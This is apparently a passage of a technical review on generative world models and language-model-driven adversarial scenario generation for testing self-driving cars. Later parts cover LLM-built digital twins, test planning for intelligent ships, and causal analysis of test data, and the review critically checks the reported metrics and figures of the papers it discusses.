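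UniAD did much worse on new roads and traffic. Its driving score was 0.636 when the traffic simulator steered the car and UniAD only made plans. When UniAD's plans controlled the car in closed-loop tests, it completed an average of 13.7% of four routes in Boston and Singapore, and largely failed at the first junction where it had to turn.

Yang and colleagues multiply the driving score by the share of the route completed and report an average of 0.086. For one Singapore route, they report 0.0875, but the two factors multiply to 0.122. Correcting that figure would raise the average to about 0.095, which is still very low.

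This experiment can't separate UniAD's weaknesses from the generator's. UniAD had never seen these roads, and it already detected objects less well in generated images. One control would be a planner that receives the exact layout instead of images. If that planner completed the routes, the roads and traffic would be passable, and the failure would come from either UniAD's perception or the images. Testers would still need real footage of similar junctions to determine which.

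### The generators of 2026

Newer systems use far more data and the camera layouts of cars in production. The table compares DriveArena with two of them.

| | DriveArena | ZYT-World | X-World 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 700 public scenes | Millions of 8.1-second clips from cars | XPeng's recordings, twice as many as for version 1.0 |
| Cameras | 6 | 7, four of them fisheye | 7 |
| Main conditions | Map, object boxes, text, reference image | Car's motion, camera geometry, boxes, traffic lights | Car's motion, road users, lanes, markings, traffic lights, text |
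| Length of runs | 30 seconds illustrated | 30 seconds illustrated | Over 30 seconds |
| Speed | Not reported | 4 frames per second on two GPUs | One frame per 8.7 seconds (median) in each of 12 parallel runs on four accelerators |
| Driving system tested | UniAD | None | XPeng's own |

A frame here means one image from every camera. ZYT-World's training clips have ten frames a second. If a simulation uses the same rate, the model needs 2.5 seconds to generate one second of driving. At ten frames a second, a 30-second test in X-World 1.6 would take about 45 minutes, although 12 tests can run at once. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a report from a rival car maker, lists X-World as working in real time, but it probably refers to the earlier version or a different set-up.

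A slow generator is acceptable if the simulated clock can be paused until each image is ready, but it is unsuitable for testing a physical control unit that must receive images on schedule.

ZYT-World gets its speed from distillation, in which a fast "student" model learns to imitate the results of a slow "teacher", using one denoising step instead of 40. The team deliberately kept more of the rare conditions in the training data, but rain, fog and snow together make up only about 6.3% of the clips, and pedestrians remain rare. The model has therefore had little chance to learn these conditions, and the bus scenario combines two of them, rain and a pedestrian. The training layouts come from the cars' own perception software, which sometimes misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

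XPeng went further and ran its own driving software in the simulator. It chose cases in which the software had failed, and reviewers compared how faithfully versions 1.0 and 1.6 of the simulator reproduced each failure. Version 1.6 did better in 19% of cases, about equally well in 77.4% and worse in 3.6%. XPeng adds the first two figures to get 96.4% and rightly warns that this is not a success rate. If version 1.0 reproduced only 30% of the failures, for example, many of the cases rated about equal would be ones that neither version reproduced.

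A tester needs the absolute rate. It would also help to know how often the simulator makes the software fail in situations it handled correctly on the road, because engineers could waste weeks trying to fix those failures.

The report also compares planned paths only in relative terms. On video from version 1.6, the software's planned path ended on average 20.9% closer to the endpoint it planned on real video than it did with version 1.0. Without the actual distances, readers cannot tell whether the difference fell from 1 metre to 0.79 or from 10 metres to 7.9, which would mean very different things for a test.

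Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 30 separate scenes. They found fewer or less serious visual defects in version 1.6 for 17 scenes and in version 1.0 for 11, and the other two were ties. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. XPeng also says that training its driving software in the simulator led to improvements that road testers noticed, but it gives no figures.

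To make up for the shortage of accidents in the training data, Xiaomi's team added simulated collisions and road departures from the CARLA simulator, and other scenes from the graphics programs Blender and Unreal Engine 5. It also used an open-source video generator to add hazards to 10,000 real clips. The team checked each prompt for plausible reaction times and braking distances, and people reviewed the finished videos. Some of what the model has learned about crashes therefore comes from other simulators and generators, so its reliability in a crash test depends on theirs.

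### The Fréchet measures

Developers usually judge generated images by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. A network trained to recognise objects, called Inception, converts every real and generated image into a long list of numbers describing its content. FID compares the two collections of lists through their means μ and covariance matrices Σ, which record how the numbers vary together:

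FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½).

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and two collections with the same mean and covariance score zero. With only one number per image, FID would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For example, means of 0 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 would give an FID of 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

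FID treats each frame separately, so shuffling the frames of a video wouldn't change it. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) applies the same formula to the output of a network that processes whole clips, so it can detect flicker and unnatural motion.

Both measures compare collections, so neither can show whether a particular scenario came out as requested. If a generator produced perfect images but swapped two scenarios, putting the pedestrian in the motorway test and the empty motorway in the pedestrian test, its FID would be the same as if every image were in the right place.

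The results for *ZYT-World* show this is a practical problem. The team ran a fixed object detector on generated and real videos of the same scenes and scored how well the detections matched, from 0 to 1.

| Version | FID | FVD | Match between detected objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 40 steps | 11.64 | 116.58 | 0.712 |
| Student, 4 steps | 10.52 | 118.22 | 0.567 |
| Student, 2 steps | 9.97 | 102.50 | 0.574 |
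| Student, 1 step | 11.83 | 123.28 | 0.581 |

The two-step student has better FID and FVD than its teacher, but the objects detected in its video match the real video much less closely. The one-step student, the version meant for closed-loop use, has an FID within 2% of the teacher's but an 18% lower detection match. Detection match is more relevant than FID for testing. A developer who chose by FID alone would pick the two-step student and might not notice missing or misplaced objects.

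The ZYT team calls all these measures proxies that cannot replace a closed-loop test of driving software.

FID and FVD also depend on the data. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) finds that resolution and frame rate seem to strongly influence nuScenes results. ZYT-World's scores come from an internal test set, so they can't be ranked against those results. HorizonDrive reports an FID 52% lower and an FVD 37% lower than the strongest comparable systems on nuScenes, where clips last about 20 seconds. It offers only example videos for runs of a minute or more, so the figures don't show how well it controls errors over the longer runs it was designed for.

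Later benchmarks measure other qualities. ACT-Bench introduced a check of whether the car in a generated video follows the specified path, according to *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for vehicle dynamics. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five aspects, including geometry and how well they follow actions, and found none that did well on all five.

### Generated, reconstructed and hand-built worlds

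Graphics engines and reconstruction programs are two alternatives to generators for producing camera images. Graphics engines such as CARLA draw scenes from 3D models built by people. Bench2Drive, the benchmark that *Comfortably Stuck* examines, uses CARLA for 220 routes, each containing one unusual situation. Reconstruction programs turn recordings of a real place into a 3D scene and render it from new positions. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting an open-source driving system, uses three reconstruction-based simulators: AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey.

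| | Graphics engine | Reconstructed scene | Generated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Anything that someone has modelled | Best near the recorded route | Layout, lights and weather, within what the training data covered |
| Labels | Exact | From annotations of the recording | The requested layout, if the generator followed it |
| Repeatability | High with fixed settings | High with fixed settings | Requires the same random noise, model and software |
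| Main cost | Building models and maps | Recording and processing each place | Training the generator, then computing every frame |

For a first test of the bus scenario, a graphics engine is probably the best choice. The tester knows exactly when the pedestrian becomes visible and can repeat the run with the bus half a metre further forward. However, a system that detects pedestrians in CARLA's images may not detect them in real ones, which look different. A test can also be unsound even when the graphics are exact. *Comfortably Stuck* found that Bench2Drive's controller steers towards the next target point and overrides the driving model.

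Reconstruction largely solves the problem of making recorded places look realistic. In the AlpaSim tests in *Lao Siji*, however, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, which causes the same false collisions as simple replay. The images also become less reliable as the car moves away from the recorded route, because the cameras never captured some of what would be visible from its new position.

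Generated scenes are the easiest to vary, but two runs match only if they use the same random noise. Even then, a faster version of the software may change the images slightly. XPeng found a difference of roughly half a brightness level out of 255 between its fast and reference versions, which is invisible to a person and probably harmless. A new version of the generator could change the images far more, so test centres should keep the old one, as with model-driven opponents.

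Several teams now combine reconstruction and generation. XPeng's X-World 1.6 can use a reconstructed scene as a guide to buildings and roadside structures, while the generator adds traffic and fills in what the cameras missed. *MagicDrive3D* (2024) generates a video first and then reconstructs a 3D scene from it. Views of the scene are consistent from every angle, although the place may not exist. XPeng's approach looks more useful for regression tests, which check whether a software update has fixed a known failure, because it starts from the street where the failure happened.

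### Language models that write digital twins

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular physical object that engineers update with data from the original. In *Generative digital twin modeling based on large models*, Liang and Fan (2026) use language and vision models to produce the geometry for such copies. Their system, CAD-LDT, takes images, 3D scans and written requirements for a part. It converts the requirements into structured constraints, such as "hole B must share an axis with A to within 0.05 mm", and passes dimensions and constraints to CadQuery, a program that builds 3D models from code. As in the driving tools of the previous sections, the AI model produces a structured description, and conventional software builds from it.

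They adapted two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaVA and LLaMA, and used DeepCAD, a dataset of about 178,000 mechanical parts. The geometry score below is the volume that the generated and correct parts share, divided by the volume they cover together.

| | Geometry score | Constraints met | Time per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with an adapter | 75.3% | 81.2% | 12.4 s |
| LLaVA-7B | 79.1% | 85.7% | 9.8 s |
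| CAD-LDT | 83.6% | 91.3% | 7.2 s |

The constraints matter most for engineering, because a shaft can overlap almost perfectly with the correct shape and still not fit its hole. When Liang and Fan removed the component that encodes them, the share of constraints met fell to 71.4%, and the share of failed models rose from 2.1% to 27.3%. This is good evidence for giving the model explicit rules instead of having it infer them from examples.

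A second test used the main assemblies of a machine tool. CAD-LDT got 8.7% of the key dimensions wrong, compared with 14.3% for LLaVA-7B. The reported feature completeness scores are 75.3, 79.1 and 83.6, identical to the three geometry scores for single parts. Three matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The completeness scores may be a copying error, so they add no independent evidence that the method works on larger machines.

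CAD-LDT produces shapes, materials and assembly relations, but no model of how a machine moves, heats up or wears out. Liang and Fan list live updating from the physical object as future work, so the system's output is currently a starting point for a digital twin. Testing a drone's flight control would also require models of aerodynamics, motor behaviour and sensor errors, and measurements from the real aircraft to validate them. Liang and Fan's experiments involve no drones or weapons. The satellite study by Dang and colleagues and the "digital twin battlefield" of Xiong and Li concern digital twins in general rather than ones written by a language model.

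## Generating adversarial cases that make a system fail

An adversarial case is a scenario chosen or altered to make the system under test fail. In the bus example, a tester could look for one by changing when the pedestrian steps out, but researchers usually use a program to search.

### The search loop

A search program proposes a scenario, runs the system in it, measures how close the system came to failing, and revises the scenario. The measurement has to be more detailed than pass or fail, because most early scenarios end without a crash and the program must rank them by how close they came to one. Gao and colleagues list common proxies for accident risk, such as the deceleration a car would need to avoid a crash and the time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their current motion.

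A program that maximised danger alone would soon propose pedestrians who run faster than any human. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

J(x) = S(x, π) − λC(x).

Here x is the scenario, π is the system under test, S is the severity of the failure and C is the implausibility of the scenario. The weight λ sets how much severity the search trades for plausibility.

In the bus example, the car travels at 40 km/h on a wet road and needs about 18 metres to stop. S is the negative of the smallest gap, in metres, between the car and the pedestrian, and the following values of C are invented.

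| Proposal | Smallest gap | C | J with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She walks out when the car is 22 m away | 4 m | 1 | −5 |
| She walks out when the car is 16 m away | 0 m | 2 | −2 |
| She sprints out at 8 m/s when the car is 4 m away | 0 m | 8 | −8 |

The search ranks the second proposal highest. With λ = 0, the second and third would tie for first place, and with λ = 5, the search would rank the first proposal highest, which is harmless. λ therefore partly determines which failures a tester finds.

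*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, Tongji University, 2025) builds a version of this objective from probabilities. For each path an attacking vehicle might take, it multiplies the probabilities that a real driver would take that path, that the system under test drives as expected, and that the two vehicles' paths collide. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which the collision term acts as S and the attacker's term as −C, with λ = 1.

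A bad enough crash can always outweigh a penalty. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), from Sun Yat-sen University, uses hard limits instead, rejecting any proposal in which an attacker leaves the road, ignores a signal or exceeds set limits on its motion. This excludes absurd scenarios, but also drivers who run red lights, much as the parser of Chen and colleagues slowed down every speeding driver.

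KG-ASG also has an unusually explicit step for revising scenarios in which the car escapes. If the car braked early, the next proposal reveals the danger later. If it steered away, the attacking vehicles block that side. If the vehicles missed each other because they arrived at different times, the program adjusts their timing so that they arrive together. With up to five retries per scene, the crash rate rose by 7 to 14 percentage points against three controllers that react to traffic.

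### What the language model does in the loop

In these systems, conventional planners, optimisers or diffusion models generate each vehicle's exact path, because language models handle long lists of coordinates poorly. The language model works at a higher level, and its role varies between systems.

A language model can choose which road user attacks the car being tested. In KG-ASG, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B picks one vehicle to cause the crash and up to two others to restrict the car's room to move without touching it. In LLM-attacker, the model writes a function that scores every nearby vehicle as a possible attacker. A simulator measures how many scenes end in a crash, and the model then criticises the function in response to one prompt and rewrites the code in response to another. Engineers can read the finished function and run it without the language model.

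Alternatively, the model can rewrite a vehicle's behaviour. *Seeking to Collide* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Tongji system that works this way. The model reads the positions and speeds in a scene, then picks an acceleration and a label such as "aggressive cut-in". The system retrieves stored code for that label to calculate where the vehicle should end up, and a planner draws a smooth path to that point. If no label fits, the model proposes a new one and writes its code.

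The model can also write the scenario as a program. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, which starts from a harmless description, such as a car driving across a junction. ScenGE retrieves relevant traffic rules, driving-test questions and common types of crash. The model then invents a threat and writes it in Scenic. In one result, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck, which is nearly the same as the bus scenario.

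Finally, a language model can steer a diffusion model. In *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the user specifies a kind of collision and a level of aggression, and the language model writes a loss function that gives lower values to trajectories closer to the request. As the diffusion model removes noise, the program adjusts the trajectories to lower the loss. The diffusion model was trained on real traffic data, so it keeps them closer to ordinary driving. Because the language model also sets the weights of the terms in the loss, it partly determines λ, and a test centre should record those weights with the results.

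### Crashes against replayed and reacting cars

The LLM-attacker experiment ran LLaMA 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, on 485 traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. The team attacked cars that replayed their recorded paths and cars that followed a policy the team had trained by reinforcement learning on recorded scenes.

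The baselines differ only in how they choose the attackers. One picks at random, another picks the vehicles with the shortest time to collision, and the third uses a "kinetic field", a formula for how moving vehicles affect driving safety. The table gives the share of scenes that ended in a collision.

| Choice of attackers | One attacker, replayed car | One attacker, trained policy | Two attackers, replayed car | Two attackers, trained policy |
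|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1% | 22.1% | 39.0% | 26.9% |
| Shortest time to collision | 54.2% | 37.9% | 76.3% | 45.4% |
| Kinetic field | 57.7% | 37.5% | 83.1% | 44.6% |
| Language model's function | 63.5% | 45.0% | 90.4% | 50.8% |

The 90.4% is weak evidence about driving software, since a replayed car cannot brake or steer away. Against the trained policy, the language model's function still did best, but by a smaller margin. The percentages are consistent with 480 scenes, in which case the function would have caused 244 crashes with two attackers, compared with 218 for the shortest-time rule. With five attackers, the function and the kinetic field tied at 54.8%. The team used the function's crash rate in simulation to improve it and does not describe setting aside separate scenes for the comparison, so the function may have had an advantage over the fixed rules.

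The trained policy also drove poorly. In a later experiment, policies trained on the same kind of recorded data crashed in about 23% of ordinary test scenes with no attacker, which is close to the 22.1% for a single random attacker in the table. A large share of the "successful" attacks may therefore be crashes that would have happened anyway. Running every scene once without the attack and subtracting those crashes would give a fairer figure.

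To assess realism, Mei and colleagues compared the attackers' accelerations with those in the recordings by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The language model's function scored 0.011 and the kinetic field 0.008. The rate of abnormal jerk, meaning sudden changes in acceleration, was 1.84% for the function and 1.86% for the kinetic field. The function therefore caused more crashes than the kinetic field with attackers that moved about as naturally. However, both measures cover only how a vehicle moves, so they can miss a driver who deliberately rams another car while accelerating smoothly.

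KG-ASG shows the same gap between a replayed car and one that reacts. Wang and colleagues, who also used Waymo scenes in MetaDrive, report that it caused collisions in 92.6% of scenes against a replayed car but 39.0% against a learned policy. CAT, an earlier method that searches among candidate trajectories, caused collisions in 91.4% and 30.3%. A simple rule-based attacker caused more than either method, at 100% and 65.6%, but its penalty for unnatural motion against the learned policy was 114, compared with 3 for KG-ASG. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, and the team warns against treating the comparison as a strict ranking.

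Its tests of the hard limits are more informative, because the team ran them all in its own setup. Removing the limits raised the crash rate only from 92.4% to 96.2%, so most of the crashes did not depend on breaking them. Even with the limits in place, the reported rates of excessive acceleration and excessive sideways acceleration were 13.0% and 19.4%, so the gate apparently allows some motion that counts as a violation under the team's own measure.

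### Online generation at Tongji

The system in *Seeking to Collide* is meant to generate attacks while the test runs. The study used two DeepSeek models and 81 Waymo scenes, 50 on straight roads and 31 at intersections.

| Method | Scenes with a collision | Mean shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0% | 1.62 s |
| Transformer that predicts several paths, most dangerous one chosen | 41% | 1.73 s |
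| Language model (V3) limited to two behaviours | 22% | 2.03 s |
| Language model (V3) with a growing library | 65% | 1.09 s |
| Language model (R1) with a growing library | 75% | 1.08 s |

Comparing the two V3 versions is most useful, because only the library changed and the crash rate almost tripled. The narrow library allowed only emergency braking and close following, so it had few useful behaviours for an intersection. The team also labelled the most dangerous behaviour in each scene by hand, and R1's choices matched 81.5% of the labels.

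The mean shortest time to collision, 1.08 seconds, is hard to reconcile with a collision rate of 75%. A scene that ends in a crash should have a shortest time near zero, so the remaining scenes would have to average about 4.3 seconds, far more than in the original recordings. Mei and colleagues probably calculate the measure in some other way, so the collision rate is easier to interpret.

The paper names neither the simulator nor the policy that drove the car, so the 75% is hard to compare with the crash rate in LLM-attacker, which depended heavily on whether the car could react. It lists extending the work to simulators such as CARLA as a future step. The system is "online" in the limited sense that it reads the traffic so far and generates a dangerous continuation during the test. The paper presents repeated adaptation to the car's responses as a possible extension.

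The attacking vehicles mostly moved realistically, with a KL divergence of 0.141 for speed and 0.138 for acceleration, and abnormal sideways acceleration in 0.17% of cases. In one example, though, the first version of an attack produced no crash, so the system revised the code until the other vehicle deliberately merged into the car's path.

### Crowding the car

ScenGE adds a second stage, in which background vehicles make the first threat worse. Liu, Guo and their co-authors generate ten background vehicles, pick the four that most influence the encounter and alter their paths. One term of the objective brings them close to the car under test, another puts them in its line of sight to the attacker, and a third keeps their motion smooth. In the final test, the vehicles follow these fixed paths.

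The main experiment ran in CARLA with eight kinds of traffic situation and 800 generated scenarios per method. It tested three driving policies, each trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, SAC or TD3). On average, the policies crashed in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios and in 75.1% of those from ChatScene, an earlier generator that also uses a language model. Crash rates for the other four baselines were between 40.1% and 49.3%.

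The 31.96% improvement over existing methods reported in the abstract matches the percentage-point gap between ScenGE and the average of all five baselines. The gain over ChatScene is 6.9 points.

Altering six vehicles instead of four lowered the crash rate to 78.1%, perhaps because the policies drove more cautiously in visibly chaotic traffic. LMDrive, a driving system built on a large language model, was much harder to disturb. Its driving score fell from 87.7 in harmless scenes to 83.7 with the attacker and 80.4 with both the attacker and the background vehicles. The last two scores each have a reported spread of about five points, so the effect of the background vehicles on LMDrive is uncertain.

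Thirty licensed drivers watched videos of 40 ScenGE scenarios and rated their plausibility 4.77 out of 5 on average. All the videos came from ScenGE, so the ratings do not show whether the drivers would have scored real near-misses higher or another generator's output lower.

The team also recreated two threats on a closed road, 15 times each. A real automated vehicle failed to react in time to an emerging pedestrian in 73.3% of runs, and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 60%. This is stronger evidence than most simulator studies offer, since it shows that a physical vehicle has trouble with these situations. However, Liu and colleagues do not establish that anyone could have reacted in time. Testing human drivers in the same layout would have made the evidence more convincing.

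### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

A crash that no driver could have prevented does not reveal a fault in the driving software. The two Tongji papers and the ScenGE paper report no check for such crashes. The omission matters most for ScenGE, whose search rewards taking away the car's room to escape. KG-ASG's supporting vehicles also take away that room, so both searches may come to favour scenarios where a crash is unavoidable.

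*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists several ways to check whether the car being tested could have avoided a crash. One keeps the attackers' paths fixed and searches for a path on which the car would not have crashed. Another calculates which positions the car could physically have reached and checks whether any of them was safe. A third compares the car's behaviour with that of a reference driver.

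These checks can give different results, because a search with advance information about the pedestrian's movements can find ways to avoid crashes that no real driver would foresee. A reference driver is a fairer standard, but testers then have to agree on how quickly that driver notices hazards and how hard they brake.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, a study from the University of Michigan-Dearborn, offer a simple working definition. They look at the last two seconds before the crash and call it avoidable if, at any moment, the car had five metres of free space to one side, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

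v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres,

where v is the car's speed and a is a braking rate of 6.5 m/s². On this definition, about 60% of the collisions their own generator caused were avoidable. The figure was 40% under one speed setting for the car and 80% under the other, so it depends heavily on the setup. The authors call the measure weak evidence, and say they chose its thresholds themselves.

The second proposal in the bus example shows why such thresholds matter. The pedestrian steps out when the car is 16 metres away, and at 40 km/h the formula requires 11 metres, so the crash counts as avoidable. But the formula leaves out reaction time and assumes good grip. The car needs 18 metres to stop on the wet road, so it hits her. A driver who had slowed to 30 km/h before passing the bus would have needed about 11 metres on the same wet road.

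Whether the software is at fault therefore depends on whether a careful driver would slow down beside a parked bus in the rain. Many would, so a check that covers only the last two seconds could miss that the car had been driving too fast all along. Running the reference driver from the beginning of the scenario is better. Testers can still score unavoidable cases by impact speed, as in the Jilin example.

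### From failures to a failure rate

The 82% crash rate in ScenGE comes from scenarios that a program made as dangerous as it could, so the rate does not measure how often a system would fail on the road. To estimate that, a tester has to know how much more often each scenario appears in the generator's output than in real traffic. Strong opponents in wargames distort overall success rates for the same reason.

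Importance weighting makes that correction. The tester draws n scenarios from the generator and calculates

p = (1/n) Σ I(x)·p(x)/q(x).

On the left, p is the failure rate in real traffic. I(x) is 1 if the system fails in scenario x and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability of the scenario in real traffic, and q(x) is the probability that the generator proposes it. If the generator proposes a scenario 100,000 times as often as it occurs on the road, a failure in it counts as 0.00001 of a failure.

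Suppose a tester draws 1,000 scenarios and the system fails in 100, each with a weight of 0.00001. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 draws gives a failure rate of one in a million. The standard error is a little under 10% of that rate. Sampling ordinary traffic would take about 110 million draws to reach the same precision.

The gain depends on the weights being similar. If one of the 100 failures had a weight of 0.01, the estimate would jump to 11 in a million, and almost all of it would come from that one run. The formula also requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the system can fail in real traffic. Otherwise some failures can never appear in the sample, and the estimate is too low.

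Dense reinforcement learning, a method that Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2023, was designed with this calculation in mind. According to Peng and colleagues, it trains only on safety-critical data, which follows from the argument about rare events in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. At critical moments, it makes one nearby vehicle more aggressive. Ghazal and colleagues describe the result as a form of importance sampling that combines natural and adversarial driving.

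Unlike a language model, the program itself sets the probability of each dangerous action. If drivers in some situation brake hard once in 10,000 cases and the program makes them do it once in ten, the ratio of the real probability to the program's is 0.001. The weight of a run is the product of these ratios. Changing only one vehicle means fewer ratios and more stable weights, though Peng and colleagues argue that it makes the joint behaviour of several vehicles less plausible.

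With a language model, q(x) is usually unknown. The model assigns a probability to each word it writes, but many different texts describe the same scenario, so a tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Commercial services may not reveal these probabilities. Later steps also change a scenario's probability, as when Text2Scenario takes a vote among ten answers or KG-ASG retries a scene until the car crashes.

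LLM-attacker keeps only the path with the highest score, so every other path has zero probability of being selected, even if a real driver might take it and cause a crash. Engineers can examine the 244 crashes in its experiment as individual scenarios, but because of this selection they cannot reweight them to estimate a crash rate.

Testers could estimate a failure rate with some of these systems if the language model chose only the scenario type and the range of each parameter, and an ordinary program then sampled values from a known distribution within those ranges. The weights would be valid, but the estimate would be a lower bound on the overall failure rate because it would miss failures outside the ranges.

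The 32 possible paths that KG-ASG's forecasting model proposes for each attacker could offer another way to estimate risk. If the model also gives each path a probability, as the one in LLM-attacker does, the tester could run all 32 and add up the probabilities of those that end in a crash. For example, if three paths end in a crash, with probabilities of 1%, 0.5% and 0.1%, the estimated risk from that vehicle in that scene is 1.6%. The estimate's accuracy would depend on the forecasts for rare manoeuvres, of which the training data contain few examples.

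## Test plans, data analysis and use by test organisations

A generator can produce thousands of scenarios, but a test centre has time and money to run only some of them. Chinese researchers have proposed using language models to choose which tests to run and to interpret the results.

### Planning tests of intelligent ships

In *A Multi-Agent Model for Automatic Test Scheme Generation via Experience Interaction*, Ren, Ma and colleagues (2026) want to automate test planning for intelligent maritime equipment. They write that testers now analyse requirements, draft plans and evaluate performance item by item, mostly by hand, which is slow and produces overly simple scenarios. The team comes from Beihang University, Hangzhou Dianzi University and the China State Shipbuilding Corporation.

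The MAEI-2D system has three agents. The first generates a test plan from a written description, using prompts that guide a language model's reasoning. The second runs the plan in a two-dimensional simulation, and the third evaluates it so that the system can improve the plan. "Experience interaction" probably means that the agents reuse lessons from earlier plans, although the abstract does not define the term.

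Suppose the system under test is a patrol boat that steers itself and must give way to ships crossing from its right. In the first draft of the plan, the boat travels north at 8 m/s. A cargo ship starts 3,000 metres east and 1,500 metres north of it and travels west at 6 m/s. If r is the ship's position relative to the boat and v is its relative velocity, the two are closest at

t = −(r · v) / |v|².

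With r = (3,000, 1,500) and v = (−6, −8), the boat and the ship are closest after 300 seconds, when they are 1,500 metres apart. The boat does not need to give way, so software that ignores other ships would pass the test. An evaluating agent could detect this and request a revision. If the second draft starts the ship 1,200 metres to the east instead of 3,000, the two come within 60 metres of each other after 192 seconds unless the boat gives way.

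A two-dimensional simulation is enough to model courses and distances, but it normally leaves out the waves that can hide a small boat from a camera. *China testing AI-powered patrol vessel in Shenzhen* (Luo, 2026) reports on a real patrol boat that engineers fitted with navigation, sensing and communication systems. In the article, Yin Yong, a professor at Dalian Maritime University, says that even an advanced laboratory simulation cannot reproduce every wave or current. Two-dimensional runs are therefore best used to reject poor plans before an expensive sea trial.

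The benefit of the revisions depends on how the evaluating agent scores the plans. If it gives higher scores to plans with more ships and worse weather, the plans will become crowded without necessarily revealing more faults. If the agent is a language model, it could also make grading errors that carry over into each revision.

Ren and colleagues say in their abstract that experiments on maritime equipment demonstrate the system's performance, but the abstract contains no figures and names no baseline. A useful comparison would take a vessel whose software has known faults and count how many a generated plan and a human-written plan each find in the same number of hours at sea. A third plan could use a method like the one in *Ship Data Simulation Test Platform*, which splits environmental, equipment and task conditions into parameters and combines them into normal, abnormal and extreme scenarios.

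Testing each agent separately also helps. *AUTOSIMTEST*, whose developers include researchers at the University of Innsbruck, is a framework for small drones in which language-model agents create scenarios, prepare the simulator, write missions and analyse results. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) reports runs with two flight controllers, PX4 and ArduPilot, an assessment of each agent, and feedback from drone developers. As with the fields of a Text2Scenario file, small error rates add up. If three agents each work correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three work correctly in only 73% of cases.

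### Fewer trials and better questions

A planning agent can also try to reduce the number of trials. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on agents for manufacturing, describes test agents that write an outline from evaluation metrics and product characteristics. They then use design of experiments, a branch of statistics that spreads a small number of trials over many conditions. For the patrol boat, three conditions with two values each would give eight combinations, but a standard design needs only four trials:

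| Trial | Sea | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Day | Heavy |
| 2 | Rough | Day | Sparse |
| 3 | Calm | Night | Sparse |
| 4 | Rough | Night | Heavy |

These trials cover every pair of values, but they make failures harder to explain. If the boat fails only in the fourth trial, the tester needs more trials to find out whether the cause was rough water at night, heavy traffic at night, heavy traffic in rough water, or all three conditions together.

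The agents in *Industrial Agentic AI* would also shut down the equipment if it overheats or spins too fast, and choose later test points based on interim results. Choosing later trials this way could quickly distinguish between the four explanations. But if the agent keeps returning to conditions in which the boat does badly, the tester has to correct the failure rate for that selection, as with adversarial search.

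Arranging trials well does not help if the plan measures the wrong thing. In *基于UAF的装备作战试验指标体系构建方法*, a study of how to choose measures for operational tests, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that some current operational tests amount to performance tests in extreme environments because their measures are poorly constructed. For example, a test of a reconnaissance drone might measure how long it can fly in severe cold but not whether the commander receives a target's position before the target moves.

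Cui and colleagues use conventional systems modelling to break a mission into small "meta-tasks" and derive indicators from them, with drone reconnaissance as their worked example. A language model could follow the same steps, but if its examples come from existing plans, it may well copy the fault that Cui and colleagues describe.

### Putting the data into one format

Different equipment on a joint test platform sends data in different formats. In *LLM-Based Intelligent Association Between Protocol Templates and Object Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues use language models to link the message templates to the platform's standard object models. They work at Harbin Institute of Technology and a test institute of the arms manufacturer Norinco.

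A model might correctly match one product's "hdg" field to the platform's "heading" field, but the two may use different units. Suppose the product gives angles in mils, with 6,000 to a full circle, and the platform expects degrees. A value of 300 then means 18 degrees, but the platform would accept it as 300 degrees without raising an error.

This is nevertheless one of the safer uses of a language model in testing. An engineer can check each link against the product's documentation and freeze it before the trial, so the model has no part in the trial. The task is also much narrower than writing the scenario or judging the result.

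### Language models and causal inference

Jin and Bao (2026), in *Preliminary exploration of test data analysis technology for intelligent system*, want to use language models to analyse test data from military AI. They argue that the nature of these data and the complexity of evaluating such systems cause problems for traditional methods. Their proposed architecture combines language models with causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what an action changes rather than what tends to occur alongside it.

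An invented example with two versions of a drone's target-recognition software shows why this matters. The table gives the number of successful flights.

| | Clear weather | Fog | All flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| New version | 68 of 80 (85%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

The new version looks much better overall, although it did worse in both kinds of weather. Its total is higher only because it flew mostly in clear weather. To remove the effect of weather, an analyst can calculate

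P(success | do(version)) = Σ_w P(success | version, w) P(w),

where w is the weather and "do" means that the tester sets the version, instead of taking the flights as they happened. Half of all 200 flights took place in fog, so the adjusted success rates are 70% for the old version and 62.5% for the new one.

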